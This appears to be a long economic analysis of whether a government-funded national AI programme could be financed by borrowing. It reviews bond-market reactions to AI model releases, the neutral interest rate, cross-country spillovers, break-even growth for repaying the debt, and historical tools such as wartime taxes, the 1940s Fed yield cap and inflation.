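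Bond prices in early December gave little sign that investors expected an explosion in growth. The ten-year yield was about 5 per cent and expected inflation was 2.1 per cent, so the real yield was roughly 3 per cent. With the values in the example, a real yield of 3 per cent corresponds to ordinary growth of 1 per cent per person and no risk of extinction. Expected growth may be even lower, since the 3 per cent also includes a term premium and any effect of the deficit.

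### How yields move when new models appear

If the formula describes how investors think, impressive AI news should raise long-term yields. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* and found the opposite. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

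The fall in yields began 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Some outsiders had access to the models by then, so the news may have leaked. Andrews and Farboodi measured yield changes over windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each release, and used a regression to handle releases whose windows overlapped.

To see whether chance could explain the result, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many kinds of bond, random dates produced changes as large about 4 per cent of the time over the shorter window and 13 per cent over the longer one. The evidence for the fall is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lasted.

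They then divided the releases by whether the forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events, moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13). Yields fell clearly only around the 17. Randomly chosen dates showed a fall that large less than 1 per cent of the time over the shorter window and 4 per cent of the time over the longer one. Dropping any one, two or three releases left the direction unchanged. Yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases, perhaps because even those slightly increased forecasters' confidence that human-level AI would arrive by 2040.

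*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also covers open-weight models, which are free to download. Its sample contains 47 models from late 2022 to 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The thirty-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The effect was close to zero when both kinds were pooled.

The evidence for a rise after open releases is weaker than the evidence for a gap between open and closed models, because in some of Björkegren's tests the rise is hard to distinguish from the general trend. The gap did not depend on how advanced a model was or, among open models, on whether a Chinese laboratory had made it. Björkegren suggests that open models let many more companies build AI into their own business, which could require more borrowing. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that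 brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back, which is evidence against the split that Andrews and Farboodi report.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, asked a broader question. Their r* is the neutral rate, which they estimate in four ways from the prices of government bonds. It rose by about one percentage point between its low in 2020 or 2021 and 2025. They added up the changes in three-day windows around different kinds of news:

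| Study | News | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi | 30 dates of mainly closed model releases | Long Treasury yields down about 10 basis points per release |
| Björkegren | 24 closed models | Thirty-year yield down 13–18 per release |
| Björkegren | 23 open models | Thirty-year yield up 11–15 per release |
| Christensen and Rudebusch | 26 dates of model releases | Neutral rate down 23–35 in total |
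| Christensen and Rudebusch | 52 events affecting the federal deficit | Neutral rate up about 20 in total |

The effect is about 1 basis point per model release in three-day windows, far less than over several weeks. Either investors learn about new models gradually, or the longer windows include a lot of unrelated news.

Deficit news explains only about a fifth of the rise in the neutral rate, and Fed meetings explain none of it, so Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Their data end in September 2025, before the AI companies' heaviest borrowing and the war with Iran.

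None of these studies contradicts the evidence on crowding out. Investors learn what AI can do from the release of a new model, and they usually learn how much AI companies want to borrow on a different day, when companies announce, for example, $50 billion in bonds.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Under the formula, the fall in yields could mean that people have become gloomier about growth. If γ is 2, a fall of 0.098 percentage points in the interest rate implies a fall of 0.049 points in expected annual growth, which is the average that Andrews and Farboodi calculate for each release in a simple model. Over 30 releases, expected annual growth would fall by about 1.5 points in total. Alternatively, investors may have lowered the annual chance they assign to an extreme outcome, whether extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points per release.

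That is hard to believe, because forecasters and investors were becoming more optimistic about AI in these years, and Andrews and Farboodi find no consistent fall in Nvidia's shares or the US stock market around the releases. They also consider the changes in belief surprisingly large and the model's assumptions unrealistic.

Other explanations for falling yields are consistent with rising growth. In a model by Caleb Maresca, AI enriches people who own shares but threatens the wages of others, who then save more in safe bonds. Ricardo Caballero argues that the rich save more of any gain, so if AI mainly enriches shareholders, they will want to hold much of their new wealth in safe assets. People might also save more because the future is less certain, but Andrews and Farboodi find that this explains very little in their simple model.

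Third, AI may make the government better able to repay its debt. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that growth raises tax revenue much more than federal spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more to its holders, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. If investors took full account of this, nominal yields would fall by about 70 basis points.

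On those figures, investors would need to expect only about 0.013 percentage points more growth a year for the ten-year yield to fall by 9 basis points, the fall reported for the fifteen days around earlier releases. The pessimistic explanation would require a far larger change in expectations.

Andrews and Farboodi object that insurance against a US government default did not become consistently cheaper around the releases. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Kung, Lustig and Paron expect yields to fall through lower inflation, a smaller term premium and a greater preference for Treasuries, none of which requires a change in default risk. Björkegren's finding that yields rose after the release of open models is a better reason for doubt, because those models should also help growth and tax revenue.

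These explanations have different consequences for a government planning to borrow. If yields fall because public finances look better, successful AI lowers the government's borrowing costs. If they fall because workers fear for their wages, the government may borrow more cheaply for a while but face demands to spend more on people who lose their jobs.

### Estimates for the long run

Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI will affect the neutral rate. Governor Michael Barr, quoted by Christensen and Rudebusch, has raised his estimate because AI should increase investment and reduce household saving. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, and former governor Stephen Miran expect AI to hold prices down, which would allow lower interest rates for some time.

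Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, models the advanced economies as a single market for savings. Without any new shocks, the model puts the neutral rate at between 0 and 1.2 per cent, drifting gently down. Rachel then works out how several developments would change it:

- **AI.** Productivity growth rises by 0.75 percentage points a year for a decade and 0.25 points after that. Companies raise their prices relative to costs, and a smaller share of income goes to workers. The neutral rate rises by about one percentage point over several years.
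- **Rearmament.** Military spending rises from 2.4 to 3.8 per cent of GDP. Governments borrow a third of the money, which adds 14 percentage points to debt relative to GDP by 2050. The neutral rate rises only slightly.
- **Inflation risk.** Lenders come to see government bonds as less safe, and the gap between safe and risky returns narrows by one percentage point. The neutral rate rises by about a point, much faster than in the AI scenario.

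A five-year national AI project costing 1 per cent of GDP a year would add about 5.5 percentage points to America's debt-to-GDP ratio, well under half the increase Rachel assumes for rearmament. Rachel's results therefore suggest that borrowing for AI would have little effect on interest rates, while successful AI would have a large one. Government debt also affects the neutral rate less in Rachel's model than it used to, though other estimates of that effect are higher.

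Adrien Auclert, Hannes Malmberg, Matthew Rognlie and Ludwig Straub reach a similar figure for AI by comparing the wealth that people want to hold with the assets available. These assets include government bonds, machines, buildings and company shares. As the newsletter Silicon Continent explains, if people want to hold more wealth than there are assets, they bid up asset prices, which lowers returns. Between 1950 and 2024, ageing, inequality and slower growth raised the wealth Americans wanted to hold by 415 per cent of GDP, while the supply of assets grew by only 31 per cent of GDP, so interest rates fell.

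AI could reverse the fall in interest rates. Data centres and higher expected profits create more assets for savers to hold, and faster growth makes young workers, who save less, richer compared with retired people. Four economists estimate that the slowdown in productivity growth since 1950 lowered interest rates by 118 basis points, so rates should rise by about as much if AI undid the whole slowdown. The rise would be smaller if AI made incomes much more unequal, because the rich save more.

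### When rivals borrow at the same time

Investors can move money between the United States, Europe, Britain and Japan, so heavy borrowing in one raises rates in the others. Take two countries, A and B, each with a GDP of $30 trillion and government debt of the same size. Each could borrow 5.5 per cent of its GDP for AI. Assume that rates rise by 2 basis points when debt rises by one percentage point of GDP in the whole market:

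| | Rise in A's yields | Rise in B's yields |
|---|---|---|
| Separate markets, only A borrows | 11 basis points | 0 |
| Linked markets, only A borrows | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Linked markets, both borrow | 11 | 11 |

In a linked market, country A bears only half of the effect of its own borrowing. Country B bears the other half, eventually paying $16.5 billion a year in extra interest on its existing debt, although it has built nothing. Each government therefore has less reason to limit its borrowing than it would in a separate market. If both borrow, each pays as much as it would have in separate markets, but neither could have avoided more than half of the increase by not borrowing.

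If AI then speeds up growth in A but not in B, B pays the higher rate without the growth that would help it carry its debt. Silicon Continent warns that this could happen to Europe. For each extra percentage point of interest, France would need permanent tax rises or spending cuts worth about 1 per cent of GDP, and Italy 1.3 per cent. The newsletter recommends that Europe adopt AI quickly, which doesn't require building frontier models and would cost governments far less than trying to match the American laboratories.

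American and Chinese borrowing costs are only loosely linked, because China's capital controls keep most household savings at home and help hold down its bond yields. American borrowing therefore raises costs much more for America's allies than for China. The hyperscalers have sold long bonds in euros, pounds, yen, Canadian dollars and Swiss francs, and Axios reports that borrowing costs are rising for most G7 governments.

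High American yields are therefore likely to slow the United States more than China, because a Chinese programme would draw mainly on Chinese savings at Chinese rates. The rivalry could also make American borrowing more expensive if it led China to lend less to the West. In another of Rachel's scenarios, China, other Asian exporters and oil producers reduce their holdings of Western assets from 15 to 5 per cent of the advanced economies' GDP, and the neutral rate rises even though trade barriers slow growth.

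## Whether growth from AI would repay the debt

A government that borrows to fund AI may hope that the resulting economic growth will bring in enough tax revenue to repay the debt. For that to happen, public money has to speed up AI beyond what companies would have managed alone, and better AI has to raise GDP. The extra GDP then has to bring in more tax revenue than the government spends on interest and on anything else that grows with the economy.

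### The break-even point

Suppose a national AI project leaves the US government with extra debt of 5 per cent of GDP, slightly less than the five-year programme described earlier. The interest is 0.15 per cent of GDP a year at a rate of 3 per cent, and 0.25 per cent of GDP at a rate of 5 per cent. In February CBO expected federal revenue to be 17.5 per cent of GDP in 2026. If the Treasury collects the same share of any extra GDP, then

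extra GDP needed = 5% × interest rate ÷ 17.5%

The programme must therefore raise GDP by 0.86 per cent if the government borrows at 3 per cent, and by 1.43 per cent if it borrows at 5 per cent. In a $33 trillion economy, that is about $280 billion or $470 billion of extra output a year for as long as the debt exists.

A more lenient test requires only that the debt grow no faster than the economy. With interest at 5 per cent and growth at 4 per cent, about 0.27 per cent of extra GDP would be enough. A stricter test includes the higher interest on the government's other debt. By CBO's rule that interest rates rise 2 basis points for each percentage point increase in debt relative to GDP, that costs another 0.1 per cent of GDP a year and raises the extra GDP needed at 5 per cent interest to 2 per cent.

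### How much growth AI may bring

CBO assumes that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026). That would make GDP about 1 per cent larger by 2036. At 5 per cent interest, the programme alone would have to add more to GDP than CBO expects from all AI over the decade.

CBO's assumption about the boost from AI is probably too low. According to Quartz, CBO based it on the adoption of AI applications "currently in production", and the forecast reflects economic developments only up to early December 2025. Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square in the summer of 2026 that he would assume a bigger boost, though he doubted anybody could know the right number.

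Other forecasts vary widely. *The silent wager* (Bales, 2026), a study for the German state development bank KfW, collects several. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated 0.064 points a year in 2024, while the Dallas Fed and Goldman Sachs expect 0.3. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers two scenarios in which AI adds 0.5 or 1 point a year to business productivity growth on top of CBO's assumption. GDP is then about 5 or 9 per cent higher after ten years. The paper doesn't estimate how likely either scenario is.

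The productivity statistics don't yet show whether AI has raised growth. American productivity grew by 2.3 per cent in 2024 and 2.2 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of about 1.4 per cent before generative AI, but Bales notes that the business cycle could explain the difference. Only about 18 per cent of American companies had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Electricity took 30 to 40 years to transform factories, and personal computers took more than 20 to raise productivity clearly. AI could spread faster because companies already have the computers and networks it needs. Even if that took only ten years, a government would pay a decade of interest before it received much of the revenue.

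### What the programme itself would add

Growth that private AI would have brought anyway can't count towards repaying the programme. The Treasury would have collected that revenue without borrowing anything.

There is little evidence on how much public money adds. *Pro-Productivity Policies in the US* (2025) credits America's lead in productivity to public and private research together, and to how quickly new technologies spread through its economy. That supports public research in general, but it doesn't separate the effect of government money from the other causes, and it is little evidence of what public money would add to a buildout that companies already pay for.

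The amounts give a rough idea. A programme of $330 billion a year would add about 45 per cent to what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. If the compute of the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, 45 per cent more compute is worth about three months of progress. Pooling the country's chips might gain about a year, by Berg and Ho's estimate. Suppose, generously, that the programme brings all of AI's economic benefits forward by a full year. GDP at any given date is then higher by one year's worth of AI growth:

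| AI's contribution to annual growth | Extra GDP from a one-year lead | Share of interest covered at 3% | Share covered at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points (CBO) | 0.1% | 12% | 7% |
| 0.5 points | 0.5% | 58% | 35% |
| 1 point | 1% | 117% | 70% |

On these figures, the programme covers its interest only if AI adds ten times as much to growth as CBO assumes and the government borrows at low interest rates.

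Even then, the gain in GDP may not last. If AI eventually stops adding to growth, companies working alone would bring GDP to the same level one year later than the programme would. From that point the programme would add no extra output, but the government would still owe the debt. The return would last only if the programme produced something that companies would never have produced by themselves, or gave the country a lead that kept valuable industries there.

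Borrowing also displaces some private investment. CBO's standard assumption is 33 cents for each dollar borrowed, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Alternative Long-Term Budget Projections*. At that rate, $1.65 trillion of public borrowing would displace about $545 billion. If that investment would have produced 10 per cent a year, GDP would be about $54 billion, or 0.16 per cent, lower, and the programme would have to make up that loss before it produced a net gain.

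### What faster growth does to the budget

For the country as a whole, faster growth from AI would help. Kung and Paron cite a CBO rule of thumb that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for ten years, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending, such as pensions and health benefits, falls by $43 billion. The total deficit rises by $388 billion rather than the $529 billion difference, presumably because slower growth also lowers interest rates. Extra growth of 0.1 points should have roughly the opposite effect. In CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, the total deficit for 2027 to 2036 is $24.4 trillion, so 0.1 points would remove less than 2 per cent of it.

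Bales extends the calculation to 30 years. The simulation starts from CBO's projections with AI's contribution taken out, then adds 0.2 or 0.4 points of growth a year. New debt costs 4.3 per cent throughout. Revenue rises by 1.53 per cent for every extra 1 per cent of GDP, because higher wages move people into higher tax brackets, while spending barely responds. In a second version, the government's improved finances also lower its borrowing costs, by 0.3 percentage points for each 0.1 points of growth:

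| Extra growth from AI | Debt in 2056 with yields at 4.3% | Debt in 2056 with falling yields |
|---|---|---|
| None | 185% of GDP | – |
| 0.2 points a year | 161% | 145% |
| 0.4 points a year | 139% | 113% |

Debt is about 100 per cent of GDP today, so it rises in every row. Bales treats the falling yields as an upper bound because standard theory predicts that faster growth raises interest rates. The simulation also assumes that the gains begin immediately.

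Bales assumes that revenue rises by 1.53 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in GDP, which is probably much too high. The figure comes from work by Kung, Lustig and Paron, who also give a figure of 1.07. In a scenario from Dynan and colleagues, productivity growth is 0.5 percentage points higher and GDP is 16 per cent higher after 30 years. With Bales's figure, revenue would then rise by about 1.4 percentage points as a share of GDP. CBO's own analysis gives a rise of 0.14 points, which fits 1.07 far better.

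Dynan and colleagues nevertheless find that after three decades, debt in this scenario would be 39 percentage points of GDP below CBO's projection of 175 per cent. Only 2 of the 39 points come from revenue rising faster than GDP. Another 7 come from existing debt being smaller relative to a larger economy, after allowing for higher interest rates. The other 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP.

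### Why the gain could disappoint

Those 30 points depend on Congress letting benefits and public services fall behind the rest of the economy for three decades. Discretionary spending, which Congress votes on every year, would shrink from 6.1 to 4.5 per cent of GDP. But Dynan and colleagues point out that most spending outside pensions and health care has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and neither has revenue.

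Some spending rises with wages even if Congress does nothing. New retirees' Social Security pensions depend on average wages, while existing pensions rise only with prices, so faster growth raises pension spending slowly at first. Kung and Paron estimate that an extra 1 per cent of GDP adds 0.25 per cent to Social Security spending over ten years, but 0.81 per cent by year 30. The government also has to pay its own staff more when private wages rise. For both reasons, Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model expects AI to make little difference to US debt within a decade, according to Reuters' *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*.

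Pension and health spending is already growing faster than the economy because the population is ageing. According to a calculation in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, faster productivity growth would widen the deficit to 7.9 per cent of GDP instead of 7.2, because health prices and real interest rates would rise. That result is unusual, but hospitals do have to raise pay when other employers do, which pushes up health prices.

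The break-even point depends heavily on how much government spending rises with GDP. Federal spending other than interest is about 20 per cent of GDP. If all of it kept pace with the economy, every extra $100 of GDP would bring in $17.50 of revenue and add $20 of spending, leaving nothing to pay the interest. If half of it kept pace, the government would keep $7.50, and a programme financed at 5 per cent would have to raise GDP by 3.3 per cent to break even.

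The US government taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. The top rate is 37 per cent on wages, compared with 21 per cent on company profits and 23.8 per cent on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). If software replaces a worker, income moves from the worker to the company's owners, and the Treasury usually collects less tax on it.

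Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab estimated that federal revenue would be $216 billion higher in 2030 under a rapid-growth scenario in which GDP grows by 3.3 per cent a year and workers' share of income falls. That is about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit CBO expects for that year. The gain would be roughly twice as large if workers kept their 2026 share, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026).

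Over 30 years, the difference is greater still. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI doubled the extra productivity growth to 1 point and the gains went to capital and to well-paid workers, debt would be 94 percentage points of GDP lower. If all the gains went to capital, it would be only 49 points lower. To get the second figure, they assume that the government would collect about 15 per cent of the extra capital income:

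1. New investments that just cover their cost of finance face a tax rate of about 10 per cent. For equipment alone, which would include AI chips, the rate is about 6 per cent.
2. Profits above that level, and income from existing assets, face about 28 per cent once corporate and capital gains taxes are combined.
3. Half the new income falls into each group, which gives an average of 19 per cent. They reduce this to 15 per cent to allow for tax evasion.

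At a tax rate of 15 per cent, the AI programme's break-even point rises to 1 per cent of GDP with interest at 3 per cent, and to 1.67 per cent with interest at 5 per cent. Greater inequality among workers lowers the break-even point, because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 per cent of their income in federal tax. If that fifth received all the gains, split between wages and capital as they are now, the break-even points would be 0.58 and 0.97 per cent.

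Congress could change the tax system to raise more revenue. A Brookings primer by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood discusses proposals to tax robots, computing power and AI-generated output (described in Global Government Forum, *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank*, 2026). But a government that had just borrowed to build data centres might hesitate to tax them.

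Congress might also use the extra revenue to cut taxes. In 2001 CBO projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion. Tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 soon used up much of the fiscal improvement from late-1990s growth, and two wars, a financial crisis and a pandemic followed. Kung and Paron think voters press for tax cuts when revenue is high but rarely accept tax rises when it falls short.

**Interest rates.** CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives faster productivity growth as one reason interest rates will stay above their average of the past decade. In CBO's analysis, rates rise by about as much as productivity growth does. Dynan and colleagues calculate that if rates did not rise at all, debt after three decades would be another 12 percentage points of GDP lower. The loss of this further reduction is less certain than the other losses, because long-term yields have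 so far tended to fall when companies release new AI models.

Great-power rivalry, which justified the borrowing, could also offset some of the fiscal gain from AI. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 per cent of GDP within ten years. It also estimates that five other possible effects of AI could together reverse more than half of that gain: longer lives, more people on income support, a shift of income from wages to capital, higher interest rates, and an AI arms race that raises defence spending.

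### Growing out of the debt

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the most prominent defender of the view that growth can solve the debt problem. "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this," he said in September 2026, according to Collection Industry News. He expected growth to pick up once the conflict with Iran ended.

CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, replied in October that real growth would have to be 5 to 6 per cent a year, or 7 to 8 per cent including inflation, to stabilise the debt at interest rates of 4 to 5 per cent. He argued that a strong economy brings in more revenue but also raises interest rates and, by raising wages, spending on pensions, which offsets part of the gain. He thought it implausible that growth alone would stabilise the debt.

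Bessent's case is better than that answer suggests, because faster growth should shrink the primary deficit. The debt equation gives almost the same range as Swagel, 7.1 to 8.1 per cent, if that deficit stays at 2.9 per cent of GDP. The White House assumes real growth of 3 per cent a year, compared with CBO's 1.8, and American Action Forum's *CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2027 Budget* reports that this difference is worth $7.8 trillion of revenue. That averages about 2 per cent of GDP a year over the decade. If Congress saved all of it, the primary deficit would fall to about 0.9 per cent of GDP. With 3 per cent real growth and 2.1 per cent inflation, the debt ratio would then fall by about 0.6 points a year at the government's present average interest rate of 3.53 per cent, but rise by about 0.8 points a year at the 5 per cent that new bonds pay.

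So 3 per cent growth could roughly stop the rise in debt, but only if interest rates fell and Congress neither spent the extra revenue nor cut taxes. Nothing in Congress's recent record suggests that it would show such restraint. Bessent's forecast also covers the whole economy, so even if it came true, a national AI project would deserve credit only for the growth it had caused.

Other forecasters are more cautious. Reuters reports an OECD estimate that an AI productivity surge, if it also raised employment, would leave debt across its member countries 10 percentage points of GDP lower in 2036 than it would otherwise be. Debt would still rise from 110 per cent of GDP now to about 140 per cent. Kevin Khang of the asset manager Vanguard thinks the US economy will most likely grow by 3 per cent a year through 2040. He expects this to slow the rise in US debt but not stop it, with debt reaching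 around 120 per cent of GDP by the late 2030s. He said AI was "just buying us the time" to put public finances in order.

In the IMF staff note *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024) see immense potential for productivity growth, but they focus on how taxes and public spending can spread the benefits. A government that spent the revenue this way would have less left to repay its lenders.

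### Higher rates without the growth

An American AI boom could raise interest rates in Europe but bring it much less of the growth. The Financial Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) notes that Americans who hope for an AI productivity miracle also want their country to get most of the benefits, partly at Europe's expense.

OECD research cited by Reuters suggests that AI could raise productivity in Britain as much as in the United States, but by only half as much in Italy and Japan, where fewer companies use it and the industries that benefit most are smaller. If AI raised American growth and world interest rates by one percentage point each, the gap between interest rates and growth would stay the same in the United States. In Italy, growth would rise by only half a point, so the gap would widen by half a point. Italy's debt is about 135 per cent of GDP, so once the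 government had refinanced it at the higher rates, it would need about 0.7 per cent of GDP a year in extra taxes or spending cuts to keep the debt ratio where it would otherwise have been.

Silicon Continent warns that Europe may repeat its experience with earlier information technology, which required companies to reorganise and move workers between jobs. Where employment law made this expensive, companies tended to specialise in slower-changing industries. If AI requires similar reorganisation, a European government could build a frontier laboratory and still miss most of the growth.

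European governments have one advantage in that they collect well over 40 per cent of GDP in revenue across all levels of government, so the same growth brings in more money. At 40 per cent, a programme of 5 per cent of GDP financed at 5 per cent interest would break even with 0.63 per cent of extra GDP, less than half the American federal figure. But European governments also spend more of GDP, and that spending may rise with wages too.

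The United States could lose some of the return on a public AI programme if the programme improved models that companies everywhere use. Much of the extra output would appear in other countries, whose governments would tax it, while American taxpayers would still owe the interest.

### If growth is far faster

None of these budget models covers an economy in which AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year. In such an economy, bringing AI forward by one year would raise GDP by about 10 per cent. If the Treasury collected 17.5 cents of each extra dollar, its revenue would rise by 1.75 per cent of GDP. That would cover the programme's interest seven times over at an interest rate of 5 per cent, and would still cover it at 20 per cent.

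The rest of the national debt would be harder to manage. Growth of 10 per cent per person implies a real interest rate of 21 per cent, using the simple formula that links expected growth to interest rates and the values given earlier. A government with debt equal to GDP would then need a primary surplus of about 10 per cent of GDP to hold its debt ratio steady once it had refinanced all of its debt at that rate. Until then, old bonds at low fixed rates would shrink greatly relative to GDP, so a government that had borrowed for 30 years before the boom would do very well, while one that relied on three-month bills would have to pay the new rates almost at once. The formula may exaggerate the rise in rates, especially if most of the new income goes to people who save it.

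Explosive growth would probably also make the tax problem more urgent. If AI did most of the work, taxes on wages would bring in a shrinking share of national income. The government of a very rich country could then be short of money until it found a way to tax the owners of AI.

### If the aim is security

A government may not care whether the programme pays for itself. The Manhattan Project was never meant to earn tax revenue. If the aim is to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, the interest is the cost of that protection, and any extra tax revenue reduces it. Interest on the five-year programme was about $90 billion a year at 5 per cent. If the programme also raised GDP by 0.5 per cent, the Treasury would collect about $29 billion more a year, reducing the net cost to about $61 billion a year.

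The programme could also be worthwhile for the public without repaying the Treasury. An extra 1 per cent of GDP is worth about $330 billion a year to the country, of which only about $58 billion reaches the federal government. Many good public investments, from roads to basic research, mostly benefit citizens. But lenders have to be paid out of the $58 billion, and a government that based its borrowing on the $330 billion would have to raise taxes, cut other spending or borrow again.

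## How governments pay when borrowing is expensive

If lenders want 5 per cent and growth doesn't cover the interest, a government can still pay for an AI programme by raising taxes, making lenders accept less than the market rate, letting inflation shrink its debt, cutting other programmes, borrowing for shorter periods or asking its allies to contribute. Governments have tried all of these, mostly during or after wars, and each puts the cost on different people.

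### Higher taxes

President Truman wanted to pay for the Korean War with taxes rather than borrowing. Congress raised income and company taxes in September 1950, three months after the war began, and in January 1951 it added a 30 per cent tax on unusually high profits.

| Fiscal year | Defence spending | Federal revenue | Debt held by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $13.7 billion (4.9% of GDP) | $39.4 billion | $219 billion |
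| 1953 | $52.8 billion (13.8% of GDP) | $69.6 billion | $218 billion |

Defence spending almost quadrupled, but the debt did not grow. Growth and inflation brought in roughly half of the extra revenue, and higher taxes brought in the rest. Other federal spending also fell by about $6 billion.

Paying for the Korean War with taxes required very high rates. By 1952 a company could owe 82 cents on an extra dollar of profit. Political support for tax increases was limited even in wartime. When Truman asked for another $10 billion a year in 1951, Congress approved little more than half. It let the excess profits tax expire at the end of 1953.

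An AI programme costing 1 per cent of GDP, or $330 billion a year, would require about 6 per cent more federal revenue. A tax on unusually high profits would fall on the companies that gain most from the boom. If half of Nvidia's current profit counted as excess, a 30 per cent tax on that half would raise about $39 billion a year. But Nvidia invests much of its profit in other AI companies, so some of the tax revenue would otherwise have funded the private buildout.

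### How a yield cap works

The United States relied much more on borrowing in the Second World War. Treasury debt rose from $58 billion at the end of 1941 to $276 billion four years later, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How the Fed Managed the Treasury Yield Curve in the 1940s* (2020). To keep borrowing costs down, the Federal Reserve agreed in early 1942 to hold the yield on short-term bills at 0.375 per cent and stop long-term yields from rising above 2.5 per cent. The Cleveland Fed's *The Fed's Yield Curve Control Policy* recounts that it did so despite its concern about inflation.

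Suppose the Treasury sells $10 billion of long bonds at 2.5 per cent, but savers want only $7 billion of them at that yield:

1. Without a cap, the yield would rise, perhaps to 3.5 per cent, until savers took the other $3 billion.
2. With a cap, the Fed promises to buy any bond at the price at which it yields 2.5 per cent. Commercial banks therefore buy the other $3 billion and resell the bonds to the Fed. Rose (2021), in *Yield Curve Control in the United States, 1942 to 1951*, notes that in many cases wartime banks did this immediately and without profit.
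3. The Fed pays with new money, by adding $3 billion to the banks' reserves, which are their accounts at the Fed.
4. The Treasury spends the $10 billion on aircraft, and the manufacturers and their workers deposit it in banks. Savers gave up $7 billion of deposits to buy bonds, so total deposits are now $3 billion higher.
5. The banks have more reserves than they need and can lend more, which creates further deposits.
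6. If factories are already working at full capacity, the extra money pushes up prices. Savers' bonds lose purchasing power, and the government repays them in cheaper dollars.

The Fed had to buy only about a tenth of the new wartime debt, because private investors were keen to hold long bonds. The Fed's promise not to let bond prices fall made these bonds nearly as safe as short-term bills, and they paid about two percentage points more. Investors wanted so few bills that by late 1945 the Fed held 75 per cent of them, while it held fewer bonds than before the war.

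Price controls and rationing held back inflation during the war, but it reached 14 per cent in 1947. A saver earning 2.5 per cent lost about a tenth of their savings' purchasing power that year. Lustig estimates that bondholders lost roughly a third in real terms before the cap ended.

The Treasury's savings are harder to estimate. Each percentage point that the cap took off yields saved about $2.2 billion a year on the war debt, or 1 per cent of GDP in 1945. The economic historian Allan Meltzer, whom Rose quotes, thought the capped rates of 1951 were close to what the market would have set. If so, the cap saved the most in 1946–48, when it stopped lenders from demanding a higher yield to make up for inflation.

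### Why the cap ended in 1951

The Fed began to give up its control of Treasury yields in July 1947, when it stopped fixing the yield on bills, which rose to 0.95 per cent by the end of the year. Investors then moved out of long bonds, and the Fed had to buy $10 billion of them by the end of 1948 to keep their yields from rising above 2.5 per cent.

The Korean War brought inflation back. The Fed could not fight it while it had to create money to buy any Treasury bond that investors wanted to sell. Life insurers, for example, had been selling Treasuries to the Fed and lending the proceeds to homebuyers, so a policy meant for war finance was funding a housing boom. Truman and his Treasury secretary, John Snyder, wanted to keep the cap on bond yields. The dispute lasted until February 1951, when Snyder went into hospital and left an assistant secretary to negotiate. The Treasury–Federal Reserve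 Accord of March 1951 ended the Fed's commitment to the cap.

There was no financial crisis. The Treasury let some investors exchange their 2.5 per cent bonds for ones paying 2.75 per cent, and mortgages were hard to get for several months. But the Fed did not become fully independent of the Treasury's needs. *Fiscal Dominance and US Monetary Policy* describes how, until 1975, the Fed supported the Treasury's debt sales at the expense of its own policy aims.

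A cap on Treasury yields would now save the government money only if the Fed also kept short-term rates low, even with high inflation. Because the government owes so much more than it did in the 1940s, holding all yields at 3 per cent instead of 5 would eventually cut its interest bill by about $650 billion a year, nearly twice the annual cost of the AI programme. But the Fed now pays interest on banks' reserves, which it did not do in the 1940s, at a rate close to the yield on short-term bills. If it bought $1 trillion of bonds at 3 per cent and paid 4.3 per cent on the reserves created to buy them, it would lose $13 billion a year. The Treasury would bear that loss, since it normally receives the Fed's profits.

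A cap on Treasury yields would also help private AI companies. Pension funds could sell Treasuries to the Fed and buy Amazon's bonds with the money, much as insurers once sold Treasuries to invest in mortgages.

Governments can borrow more cheaply through financial repression, which means using rules and central-bank actions to make savers or banks lend to the state below the market rate. Japan is the main recent case among rich countries. Its central bank pledged in 2016 to hold ten-year yields near zero and came to own more than half of all Japanese government bonds. Lustig argues that the cost falls mainly on poorer and younger households, which keep their savings in bank deposits and own few shares or long bonds.

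### Inflation

Even without a cap, unexpected inflation can reduce the real value of debt. About $20 trillion of US federal debt matures in more than a year and is not indexed to inflation. If inflation were five percentage points higher than expected for one year, that debt would lose about $1 trillion in real value, equal to three years of spending on the AI programme.

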